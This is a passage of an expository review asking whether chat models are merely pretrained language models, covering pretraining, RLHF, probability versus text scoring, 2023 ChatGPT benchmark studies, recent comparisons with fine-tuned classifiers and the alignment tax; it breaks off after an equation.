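# Is a chat model just another pretrained language model? Evidence from classification, reasoning and conversation

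## Pretrained models, chat models and the question about them

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text, which lets it write text one piece at a time. Developers build AI assistants from language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next across a vast collection of documents, which produces a *base model*. In *chat tuning*, developers train the base model further until it responds to requests as an assistant, which produces a *chat model*. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made chat models familiar to the public.

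Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, had by then spent years testing pretrained models. They had standard datasets and established ways to pose a task and extract an answer. If a chat model is just another pretrained model, these datasets and methods still apply, along with most of what researchers had learned using them. Some of this does not apply if chat tuning changes the model more deeply, or if a conversation differs from a single prompt in ways that matter.

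### Pretraining

Language models work on tokens, which are words or chunks of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 of them. For a sequence of tokens $X_1,\dots,X_n$, the model gives the probability of each token in view of those before it, and the product is the probability of the whole text:

$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(X_i\mid X_1,\dots,X_{i-1})$$

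Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, so that it assigns a higher probability to text people wrote. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token in the document is the right answer. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 2020 base model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia, whereas current models train on trillions.

A model must learn many facts and patterns to predict such varied text well. But Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, point out that the objective only approximates any particular goal, because the model predicts everything in the sequence and not just the parts somebody cares about. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George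 W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model from the Allen Institute for AI, also named Bush but added only the dates of his two terms.

### How researchers tested base models

For several years, the usual way to apply a pretrained model was to train it further on one task, producing a *fine-tuned model*. To sort film reviews into positive and negative, for example, a researcher collected thousands of labelled reviews and used them to update the weights of a model such as BERT. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, list the drawbacks of this approach. Every new task needs its own dataset, typically of thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. The model may do badly on inputs unlike its training data. It may also rely on accidental regularities in the dataset,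 so that a human-level score overstates how well it does the underlying task.

Brown and colleagues specified GPT-3's task in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. In the *few-shot* setting, the prompt contains a few solved examples, usually 10 to 100 in their experiments, followed by an unsolved case. In the *zero-shot* setting, it contains only an instruction. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.6% zero-shot and 29.9% few-shot, while a fine-tuned model that also had no access to documents scored 36.6%. Another test, LAMBADA, requires the last word of a passage, but the passage alone doesn't indicate that the answer should be exactly one word. A fill-in-the-blank format with solved examples raised accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%. The weights were the same throughout, so a low zero-shot score partly reflects a lack of information about the expected format.

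To grade a multiple-choice question, Brown and colleagues did not need the model to write anything. They computed the probability of each option as a continuation of the prompt and took the highest. This is *probability scoring*. It needs some care, because a long option multiplies more numbers below one than a short option does, so for most tasks they compared the likelihood per token. On three datasets they did better with a ratio,

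$$\frac{P(\text{option}\mid\text{question})}{P(\text{option}\mid\text{“Answer:”})}$$

which takes away the advantage of phrases that are common everywhere. For two-way classification they also renamed the labels, with "True" and "False" in place of 1 and 0, so that the options were meaningful words. Rae and colleagues went further and chose their tasks to suit the method. Of their 152 tasks, 20 measured plain text prediction and all the others were multiple-choice.

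The alternative is *text scoring*, in which the model writes a response and the researcher extracts the answer from it. Brown and colleagues used it where they had to, for free-form tasks such as translation. According to Lambert, text scoring is standard after chat tuning, but probability scoring is still more common for base models, which lack the question-and-answer format that text scoring relies on. Text scoring can give different results from run to run because the text is sampled, and it counts a right answer in an unexpected format as wrong. Probability scoring gives the same result each time and always yields an option, but the model might seldom write that option itself.

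### A conversation by prompt alone

With a suitable prompt, base models could already hold a conversation of sorts. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind described in 2021, did not answer questions given on their own. When Rae and colleagues gave it "What am I thinking?", it produced a first-person narrative, something like a blog post, and a series of existential questions, all of which could plausibly appear on a web page. They then wrote a prompt of about 800 tokens. The prompt described a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable, polite assistant called Gopher, and then gave a sample conversation in which they had written both parts. The software added each new message under the label "User", added the label "Gopher", and let the model continue the text. It cut the text off when the model produced the next "User" label.

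Dialogue-Prompted Gopher could hold a conversation about cell biology and supply a correct link to Wikipedia. It also said that 15 times 7 is 5, and offered to look things up, which it could not do. Rae and colleagues stressed that it was "still just a language model". The prompt changed which responses were likely but did not make them reliable.

They also extracted two-person dialogue from their web data, trained Gopher on it for about 5 billion tokens, and asked people to compare the tuned model's replies with the untuned model's. Across 1,400 ratings, people chose the tuned version 50% of the time, give or take four points. This gives only limited support to the view that a prompt is enough, because both versions received the example conversation, and the extra training was more next-token prediction on transcripts that nobody had selected for good answers.

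### Chat tuning, step by step

Later training used a different signal. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

They began with *instruction tuning*. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompt-response pairs. Instruction tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but developers commonly compute it only on the response, so that the model learns to predict responses rather than users' requests.

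The next step was a *reward model*, a separate network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. For some 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses each, and every ranking breaks down into pairs. Where a labeller preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

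The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into the probability that a person prefers $y_w$. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 for $y_w$ gives about 0.88. A single score therefore means nothing by itself. The judgements behind the scores are also noisy, as the labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Then came reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The whole procedure has the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and its objective is

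$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses, and $D$ is a set of prompts, 31,000 of them for InstructGPT. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, so the first term is the average reward of the responses that the model itself writes. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the instruction-tuned model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved away from it:

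$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The average log ratio is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. A response that $\pi$ writes four times as often as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ does enters the average as $\log 4$, about 1.4. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A penalty is necessary because the reward model only approximates what people like, and a model trained only to maximize its score can drift into repetition or nonsense. The penalty also keeps the chat model closer, by construction, to the pretrained model it came from.

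Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen few-shot prompt, so prompting closed only some of the gap. However, training on preferences lowered scores on several public NLP datasets, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of the decline by adding a term to the training objective that keeps pretraining text probable.

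A newer stage of training uses problems whose answers a program can check. A function replaces the reward model and returns 1 if, say, the final number in a mathematics problem is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which write out long reasoning before they answer, made the method prominent. A checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, and Lambert reports that many developers drop the KL penalty at this stage, which lets the model move further from the starting model. But the method can only reinforce what the model already does at least sometimes. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same reward and training can't favor one over another. Many teams therefore restrict training to problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

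### One task in three forms

Chat tuning trains a model to take input formatted with a *chat template*, the set of special tokens and formatting rules that mark who is speaking. Software wraps each message in tokens that identify it as coming from the system (standing instructions from the developer), the user or the assistant, then joins the messages into one sequence that ends where the assistant's next turn should begin. The "User" and "Gopher" labels marked the speakers in ordinary words. Different chat models are tuned with different templates.

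A single review can therefore reach a model in quite different ways.

| Form | What the model receives | How the researcher gets a label |
|---|---|---|
| Text to complete | "Review: The acting was wooden and I left early. Sentiment:" | Compares the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word |
| Instruction | "Is this review positive or negative? The acting was wooden and I left early." | Lets the model write, and looks for a label in the text |
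| Chat turns | A marker that opens the user's turn, the same instruction, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn | Lets the model write until it produces the closing marker, and looks for a label in the text |

The pairing of form and scoring in the table is customary but not required. A researcher can also read the labels' probabilities at the start of the assistant's turn, but a chat model may well begin with "This review is", which would make both labels unlikely as the first word.

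### Three claims

"Just another pretrained model" can mean several things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

Claim 1 is that *pretraining supplied the abilities*, and chat tuning made them easier to reach. Lambert calls this the elicitation view and compares the base model to a racing car's chassis, which a team keeps all season while improving the rest of the car. The Allen Institute for AI raised the average benchmark score of its small model OLMoE Instruct from 35 to 48, mainly by changing the tuning. This shows that tuning matters a lot, but not whether it drew out existing abilities or added new ones. Strong evidence that tuning adds abilities would be a task that a base model fails under every reasonable prompt, including few-shot prompts, but its chat-tuned version passes. A better zero-shot score is much weaker evidence, because a base model can also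 improve when its prompt includes examples, as GPT-3 did. A pass would not count if the tuning data contained the test questions (*contamination*). Lambert thinks the elicitation view fits light tuning better than it fits frontier models, for which developers now use a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. That share was still only about 5% for DeepSeek R1.

Claim 2 is that *the measurement methods made for base models still work*. A chat model still assigns a probability to every token, so the old test code runs on it unchanged. The claim fails if the resulting number no longer describes the model that people use. This would happen if the most probable option often differed from the one the model writes, if leaving out the chat template changed which of two models scored higher, or if a model's stated or computed confidence stopped matching how often it is right.

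The datasets may also no longer reflect how people use language models. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of NLP tasks rephrased as instructions. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Classification and question answering, the main tasks in NLP testing, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

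Claim 3 is that *one complete prompt is a fair sample of behaviour in use*. A benchmark question states the whole problem at once and the model answers once. The best argument for generalising from this is that the chat template turns a conversation into one continuous sequence, which is in effect a longer prompt. But that sequence contains the model's own earlier answers, including its mistakes, and users often leave out details until later. The standard RLHF set-up does little to prepare a model for this, because each training episode consists of one prompt and one response, and the response has no influence on the next prompt. It would count against the claim if a model solved problems stated all at once but failed when the same information arrived over several turns, or if people working with a chatbot did worse than the chatbot alone on the same questions. Such comparisons need to keep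 the content fixed and change only the form. Otherwise, a lower score in conversation might mean only that people bring harder problems to a chatbot than benchmarks contain.

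## ChatGPT on standard NLP datasets in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT without benchmark results, so outside researchers measured it themselves. Over the following months, several groups tested it on datasets already used in NLP for models such as BERT and GPT-3. They treated it as one more pretrained model, giving it an instruction with each test item, scoring its answers, and listing the scores alongside earlier ones.

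Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) came closest to a before-and-after comparison in *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?* They compared gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offered to programmers, with text-davinci-003, a slightly older OpenAI model that continues a single prompt without separate user and assistant turns. They tested both models on 20 datasets covering seven types of task: reasoning, natural language inference (deciding whether one text follows from another), reading comprehension, dialogue, summarization, named entity recognition (finding the names in a text and classifying what they refer to) and sentiment analysis.

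Every test was zero-shot and used text scoring. The sentiment prompt, for instance, told the model to answer with exactly "positive" or "negative". For the reasoning datasets, Qin and colleagues also tried *chain of thought*, in which the model writes reasoning steps before its final answer, using two prompts. The first added "Let's think step by step" to the question. The second repeated the question and the model's reasoning, then ended with a phrase like "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is" for the model to complete.

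### Gains and losses

Comparing the better of each model's two scores on each reasoning dataset, ChatGPT scored higher on 13 of the 20 datasets, lower on six and the same on one. The table shows some of the largest differences and a few of the small ones.

| Dataset and prompt | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), direct answer | 12.6 | 23.8 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 59.5 | 78.9 |
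| Coin Flip (tracking a coin), direct answer | 49.0 | 21.8 |
| Coin Flip, chain of thought | 97.8 | 65.8 |
| COPA (everyday causes and effects), direct answer | 93.0 | 78.0 |
| COPA, chain of thought | 64.0 | 82.0 |
| SST2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 88.8 | 93.7 |
| SAMSum (summaries of chats) | 32.4 | 31.0 |
| CoNLL-2003 (named entities) | 53.5 | 53.2 |

ChatGPT improved on text-davinci-003 most consistently in arithmetic, though even there the prompt mattered more than the model. Adding a sentence to the prompt to elicit chain-of-thought reasoning raised text-davinci-003's accuracy on GSM8K by 47 points, more than twice the 19-point gap between the two models when both reasoned this way. But the same sentence lowered ChatGPT's accuracy on AddSub, an easier arithmetic dataset, from 88.6% to 83.5%, and by a few points on two datasets of commonsense questions.

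A Coin Flip problem starts with a coin that is heads up, describes people who either flip it or leave it alone, and asks whether it is still heads up. Guessing would score about 50%. ChatGPT scored 21.8% without chain of thought, which is too low for inability alone to explain. The model must have given answers other than yes or no, or have been wrong in some systematic way. COPA has only 100 questions, each asking for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. ChatGPT was 15 points behind with a direct answer and 18 points ahead with chain of thought, so which model did better on this dataset depended on the prompt.

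Automatic scoring also made some results harder to interpret. On SST2, both models sometimes answered "neutral" or "mixed" despite the instruction, which counted as a mistake, so a higher score could mean better judgement of reviews or just fewer answers outside the allowed labels. SAMSum uses ROUGE, a family of measures of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. ChatGPT's summaries averaged 36.6 words, against 23.3 for text-davinci-003 and 20.0 for the human ones. Qin and colleagues suspected that the extra length lowered ChatGPT's score. When they asked it for no more than 25 words, the average fell to 22.8, but the ROUGE score also fell slightly, from 31.0 to 30.6.

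Laskar, Bari and colleagues (2023) also found, in *A Systematic Study and Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT on Benchmark Datasets*, that ChatGPT scored below the best summarization systems on ROUGE, but their annotators preferred ChatGPT's summaries. For this task at least, the dataset was still useful as a source of texts to summarize, but ROUGE no longer matched readers' preferences.

### A change of preference on RTE

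RTE is a natural language inference dataset of 277 text pairs, where the model has to decide whether the second text follows from the first (entailment). ChatGPT scored 85.9% and text-davinci-003 scored 80.1%. Qin and colleagues took this as a sign that ChatGPT was better at inferring how sentences relate, but it was more accurate than text-davinci-003 on only one of the two classes and less accurate on the other.

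Given the class sizes, these percentages can be converted back into numbers of pairs. Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT*, used the same 277 pairs and report 146 in the larger class and 131 in the smaller. Entailment must be the larger class, because the class scores reproduce both published totals with 146 entailment pairs, whereas with 131 they would give 85.2% and 81.2%.

| | Entailment (146 pairs) | No entailment (131 pairs) | All 277 pairs |
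|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 70.6%, or 103 right | 90.8%, or 119 right | 80.1%, or 222 right |
| ChatGPT | 92.5%, or 135 right | 78.6%, or 103 right | 85.9%, or 238 right |
| Change | 32 more | 16 fewer | 16 more |

Both models gave only the two permitted answers on this task, so the counts also show how often each answered "entail". ChatGPT did so 163 times and text-davinci-003 did so 115 times, while "entail" was the correct answer 146 times.

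A model could score each pair by how well the first text supports the second, and answer "entail" when the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the model classify more entailment pairs correctly but also misclassify more of the others. If the old threshold was too strict, total accuracy goes up, even though the model ranks the pairs exactly as before and understands them no better.

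Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, has a measure that separates the two effects:

$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of entailment pairs that the model labels "entail", and $F$ is the share of other pairs that it gives the same label. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share to a position on the standard bell curve. If the scores in the two classes form bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold changes $H$ and $F$ but not $d'$. For text-davinci-003, $H$ is 0.706 and $F$ is 0.092, so $d'$ is 1.87. For ChatGPT, $H$ is 0.925 and $F$ is 0.214, so $d'$ is 2.23.

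A model with a $d'$ of 1.87 and the best possible threshold would score about 82.5%. On these assumptions, a changed preference for one label explains at most 2.4 of the 5.8 points, and the rest would come from telling the classes apart better. However, the difference between the two values of $d'$ is only about 1.3 times its standard error (treating the two sets of answers as independent), so 277 pairs are too few to be confident of that improvement.

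The change of preference probably extends beyond one small dataset. On BoolQ, which has 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages, ChatGPT was 7.8 points better than text-davinci-003 when the answer was yes and 6.0 points worse when it was no. Qin and colleagues conjecture that human feedback may have favoured factual statements. On SST2, however, ChatGPT improved on both positive and negative reviews, so a shift from one label to the other cannot explain the gains.

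Rewording the prompt can also change the RTE score more than changing the model did. Kocoń and colleagues first measured an F1 score of 88.1 on RTE, then tried four other prompts, which scored between 75.1 and 81.2. (F1 combines precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it finds.) They had switched to OpenAI's official interface before trying the new prompts, so the wording may not account for all of the drop.

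### The distance from specialised systems

Qin and colleagues also compared ChatGPT with the best earlier results, which their summary labels "fine-tuning". The label is misleading for the reasoning datasets, where the figures are few-shot scores of large prompted models such as Codex and PaLM. The figures for the other seven datasets do come from fine-tuned models, which beat ChatGPT on every one, by margins ranging from under 4 points on SST2 and BoolQ to 41 points on CoNLL-2003, where the best system had an F1 of 94.6. Fine-tuned models' scores also varied widely. On the dialogue dataset MuTual, ChatGPT's 76.2% was better than fine-tuned BERT (65.7%) and RoBERTa (69.5%), but well below a system designed for dialogue (93.5%).

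Breaking down the CoNLL-2003 result by type of name helps explain it. ChatGPT's F1 was 87.2 for people but 4.1 for "miscellaneous", a class whose limits the annotators had to define with their own rules. ChatGPT labelled "Bowling" as miscellaneous, which is a defensible reading of the word but doesn't match the dataset's definition. A fine-tuned model is trained on thousands of examples of what the annotators meant.

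Kocoń and colleagues cast the net wider, with 25 tasks and more than 38,000 prompts. Many of the tasks were subjective, such as detecting sarcasm, aggression or emotion. For each one they calculated how far ChatGPT fell short of the best specialised system:

$$\text{loss}=100\%\times\frac{\text{best system}-\text{ChatGPT}}{\text{best system}}$$

ChatGPT scored below the best system on every task. Its loss, the gap as a percentage of the best system's score, averaged 25.5% and was smallest on RTE, at 4.4%. Without the eight emotion tasks, the average was 12.8%. Much of that difference comes from a single dataset, GoEmotions, in which the model picks from 28 labels for a Reddit comment. Five of the eight emotion tasks are versions of it, and leaving out only those five lowers the average to 16.2%. The same gap in points also produces a larger percentage loss when the best system's score is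 low. On GoEmotions, ChatGPT scored 25.6 and the best system 52.8, a loss of 52%, while a gap of 21.5 points on the reading test SQuAD was a loss of only 24%.

ChatGPT lost some points for answers that experts considered acceptable. Kocoń and colleagues took 100 random cases from each of four datasets in which ChatGPT disagreed with the human label, and asked a psychologist and a linguist to judge both answers. The experts could accept both if the text allowed two readings. They accepted the human label more often on aggression and on the sentiment of tweets. On GoEmotions, they accepted ChatGPT's answer in 73% of cases and the human label in 61%, and on a dataset of unhealthy online comments, 81% and 43%. These results show that a fine-tuned model's lead on such tasks comes partly from predicting how one group of annotators would label a text. They don't show that ChatGPT was the better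 annotator overall, because the experts judged only disputed cases.

Two other large studies had similar results. Bang, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2023), in *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity*, tested the version of 15 December 2022. ChatGPT beat the best earlier zero-shot result on 9 of the 13 datasets that had one, and beat fine-tuned models on four datasets. However, they used only 30 to 200 items per task, and with 30 items each answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. Laskar and colleagues evaluated 255,000 responses across 140 tasks. On SuperGLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, fine-tuned models were ahead on most datasets. One of these was WiC, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. ChatGPT scored 62.1% and fine-tuned PaLM scored 78.8%,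 compared with 50% for guessing.

### Two tuned models

These results don't isolate the effect of chat tuning, because text-davinci-003 had already been through instruction tuning and RLHF. Laskar and colleagues describe ChatGPT as the next model in that series, with dialogue data added to both stages. The differences that Qin and colleagues found between the two models therefore reflect the dialogue data together with anything else that OpenAI changed. The drop on Coin Flip is not evidence that chat tuning in general damages reasoning, and the gain on GSM8K does not show that tuning added an ability that the model lacked after pretraining.

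Their tables do contain several large base models, including Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Given a few worked examples with chains of thought, PaLM scored 100% on Coin Flip and 99.4% on joining the last letters of words. ChatGPT scored 65.8% and 70.2% on these tasks without examples. On GSM8K, PaLM scored 56.9% and ChatGPT 78.9%. The Coin Flip and last-letter results fit the claim that pretraining supplied the abilities. But PaLM is a different company's model and had examples that ChatGPT lacked, so this comparison can't settle the question either.

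ChatGPT's scores varied between studies and between versions of the model. On COPA, Qin and colleagues got 78% with a direct answer and 82% with chain of thought, while Laskar and colleagues got 94%, about the same as the 93% that had made text-davinci-003 look better. Laskar and colleagues also ran the December 2022 version and gpt-3.5-turbo on 11 tasks that other researchers had chosen because larger models did worse on them. The older version scored 3 points higher on average with chain of thought and 25 points higher without it. On a task that redefines the plus sign as a digit, the older version got 86% right with direct answers and gpt-3.5-turbo got 22%.

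The groups also handled unusable answers differently. Qin and colleagues counted an answer outside the list as an error. Kocoń and colleagues left such answers out of the score, for instance when ChatGPT named the emotion "determination", which was not one of the 28 options. Laskar and colleagues had people read the responses that a script could not interpret. Probability scoring would have avoided the problem. With text scoring, part of the result depends on these choices, so two published scores for "ChatGPT" on one dataset may differ for reasons unrelated to the model's abilities.

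### Chat models against fine-tuned classifiers in 2025 and 2026

The CoNLL-2003 score of 53.2 was low even for GPT-3.5. *DE-NER* (2026) reports 70.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same dataset with an ordinary zero-shot prompt, so much of the original gap may have come from how Qin and colleagues posed the task. Newer models have narrowed it further. *DiZiNER* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) lists an F1 of 52.5 for the early ChatGPT, 81.8 for GPT-5 mini and 92.4 for a fine-tuned BERT-base, a small model from 2018. Over 13 entity datasets, their averages are 37.1, 62.3 and 82.1. GPT-5 mini dates from 2025 and was never OpenAI's strongest model, so its strongest current model would probably do better.

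Kim and Yoon's method improves the instructions without human labels. Eight open models annotate the same texts, and GPT-5 mini rewrites the instructions based on where their annotations differ. On the texts used for this refinement, the open models gained an average of 14.9 points between the first round and their best one. On the test sets, the method averaged 68.4, compared with 62.3 for GPT-5 mini alone. Clearer instructions therefore help, but the method still scores about 14 points below BERT-base.

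Several other studies make direct comparisons, and chat models score higher in some of them. *IntLawNER* (Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli, 2026) tests models on finding treaties, resolutions, court cases and other references in international legal texts. *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) tests models on identifying which posts from four mental-health forums came from the anxiety forum. *PrionNER* (2026) covers entities in research articles on prion diseases. All scores in the table are F1 scores out of 100.

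| Task | Best prompted model | Best small fine-tuned model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| References in international law | Claude Opus 4.6 with five examples: 87.3 | XLM-RoBERTa: 84.9 | Skura and colleagues |
| Posts about anxiety | Claude Sonnet 5, zero-shot: 84.6 | Encoder with 110 million parameters: 83.1 | Huynh and Pham |
| News entities (CoNLL-2003) | GPT-5 mini, zero-shot: 81.8 | BERT-base: 92.4 | Kim and Yoon |
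| Entities in prion research | Gemma-4-31B, zero-shot: 71.4 | Supervised system: 81.9 | *PrionNER* |

The legal result shows that chat models are now good at classification when there are few labelled examples. The whole dataset has fewer than 3,000 sentences, and some labels are rare, so a fine-tuned model has little to learn from. On one rare label, which covers non-binding texts such as declarations and action plans, Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of only 17.5 with the written definitions alone, and 70.8 after five well-chosen examples were added. However, Claude Opus 4.6 had also drafted the labels, and the human annotators left 89.6% of them unchanged, which must favour it to some extent. GPT-5.5, which had no part in the labelling, scored 86.1, still slightly above XLM-RoBERTa.

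On the anxiety posts the lead is small and depends on which chat model is used, since GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 80.6. Huynh and Pham also checked how much each score depended on a single word. Each post's label was the forum it came from, and 69.3% of the posts from the anxiety forum contain "anxiety" or a variant of it. When they deleted such words, scores fell by between 8.6 points (a zero-shot frontier model) and 25.4 points (a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters). This is the reliance on accidental regularities that Brown and colleagues had warned of in fine-tuned models.

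Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) ran the broadest test in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*. They replaced the model in each of 24 recent NLP papers with Jev, a commercial "typed decision model" that receives a text and a question with fixed options and returns a probability for every option. This is in effect probability scoring. They kept each paper's test items, label definitions and measure of success, which gave them 46 English test sets.

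With a zero-shot prompt, Jev matched or beat the paper's method on 12 of the 46 test sets. Most of the pattern is explained by whether the paper's method was trained on the paper's own labels. Jev succeeded on all eight test sets where it was not, but on only 4 of the 38 where it was. Jev did well on yes-or-no judgements (5 of 6 test sets) and failed on all five test sets with more than 300 possible labels. Similar services from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft mostly did well on the same test sets as Jev, and badly on the same ones. Because 15 of the 24 papers were picked for looking hard, 12 in 46 is not an estimate for NLP as a whole. Jev is not a chat model, but it did about as well as or better than the papers' own prompted language models on 22 of the 30 test sets that had one.

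Jev most often fell short because a label followed a rule that its name doesn't reveal, as with "miscellaneous" in 2023. In one hate-speech dataset, the label "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the author's own group. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, whereas the annotators had applied it to 150. Šuppa and Kopčan tested this explanation by adding such rules to the questions. Scores rose by 2.5 points, so unstated rules matter. But a full search for better questions, guided by labelled examples, added 14.4 points, so stating the rules provides only a small part of the improvement possible with labelled examples.

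They then gave every method the same 500 training labels, plus a validation set, and measured how much of the gap between Jev's zero-shot score and the score of the paper's method each one closed. Fine-tuning a small model such as RoBERTa closed a median of 59%. Searching for better questions without changing Jev's weights closed 72%. Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model with 27 billion parameters, closed 97%. Labelled data are therefore still useful, but fine-tuning a small model is no longer necessarily the best way to use them.

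Large fixed sets of labels remain difficult for prompted models. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), frontier chat models trailed a fine-tuned local model by 15 to 20 points on a scheme of 51 subcategories. GPT-5 invented subcategories, much as ChatGPT had invented emotions. Prompted models also have trouble finding where a name begins and ends. In *NER-D* (2026), a collection of German entity datasets, zero-shot models including GPT-5.4 mini averaged between 43 and 51 F1, and fine-tuning the open models made them better at finding these boundaries.

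Models that reason at length have not consistently closed these gaps. *Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) compared 504 combinations of models and settings on sentiment and emotion datasets. Reasoning raised F1 by up to 16.0 points when there were 27 emotions to choose from, but lowered it by up to 19.9 points when the only choice was between positive and negative. The mixed results of chain of thought in 2023 were therefore not only due to the limits of early models. More capable models do help in some cases. *VRLLM* (2026), which classifies transaction records rather than ordinary text, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better than earlier frontier models when given no training examples. It still concludes that the task needs supervised training, partly because prompted models give coarse scores. GPT-6 Astra used only 266 different values for 10,000 transactions, which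 makes it hard to rank them finely.

Small models therefore remain a strong choice for routine tasks with plenty of labels. Fine-tuned BERT models beat prompted language models on Turkish sentiment in *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) and on classifying reports of armed conflict in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), where some of the prompted models were thousands of times larger. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that fine-tuned BERT-family models matched and often beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost and delay. A chat model has the advantage when labels are scarce, when the categories mean what their names suggest, or when the task is likely to change before anyone could collect a training set.

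## GPT-4 and open models tested before and after chat tuning

Asking the same questions of a base model and the chat model built from it is a cleaner test of chat tuning than comparing ChatGPT with text-davinci-003. OpenAI ran such tests on GPT-3 and GPT-4, and outside researchers can run them on open models when the developer releases both versions.

### The alignment tax

InstructGPT scored lower on some public NLP datasets after plain RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues called this an *alignment tax*, meaning that training a model to follow people's intentions made it worse at some tasks. They worried that a large loss would give developers a reason to prefer untuned models. Besides SQuADv2 and DROP, they highlighted losses on translation from French and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description.

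The table gives zero-shot scores for the 175-billion-parameter model at each stage. RTE (inference) and SST (film reviews) are datasets on which Qin and colleagues later tested ChatGPT.

| Dataset | Scoring | GPT-3 | Instruction tuning | Plain RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Text | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | Text | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | Text | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
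| HellaSwag | Probability | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| RTE | Probability | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| SST | Probability | 89.8 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 90.0 |

The big losses are all on tasks where the model writes its answer. On tasks where the researchers compared the probabilities of fixed options, scores fell by about four points on HellaSwag and rose on the two classification datasets. Part of the losses may therefore come from how the tuned model words its answers. DROP scores an answer by the words it shares with a reference such as "25 to 44", so a full sentence containing the right answer loses points.

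The few-shot scores on DROP support this for instruction tuning but not for RLHF. With solved examples in the prompt, the instruction-tuned model scored 35.9 and GPT-3 scored 35.3, so the 12-point gap in the zero-shot scores disappeared. The model trained with plain RLHF scored only 27.8 even with examples, which suggests that reinforcement learning had changed more than the default answer format.

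The term that Ouyang and colleagues added to reduce the tax comes after the plus sign:

$$\text{RLHF objective}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big]$$

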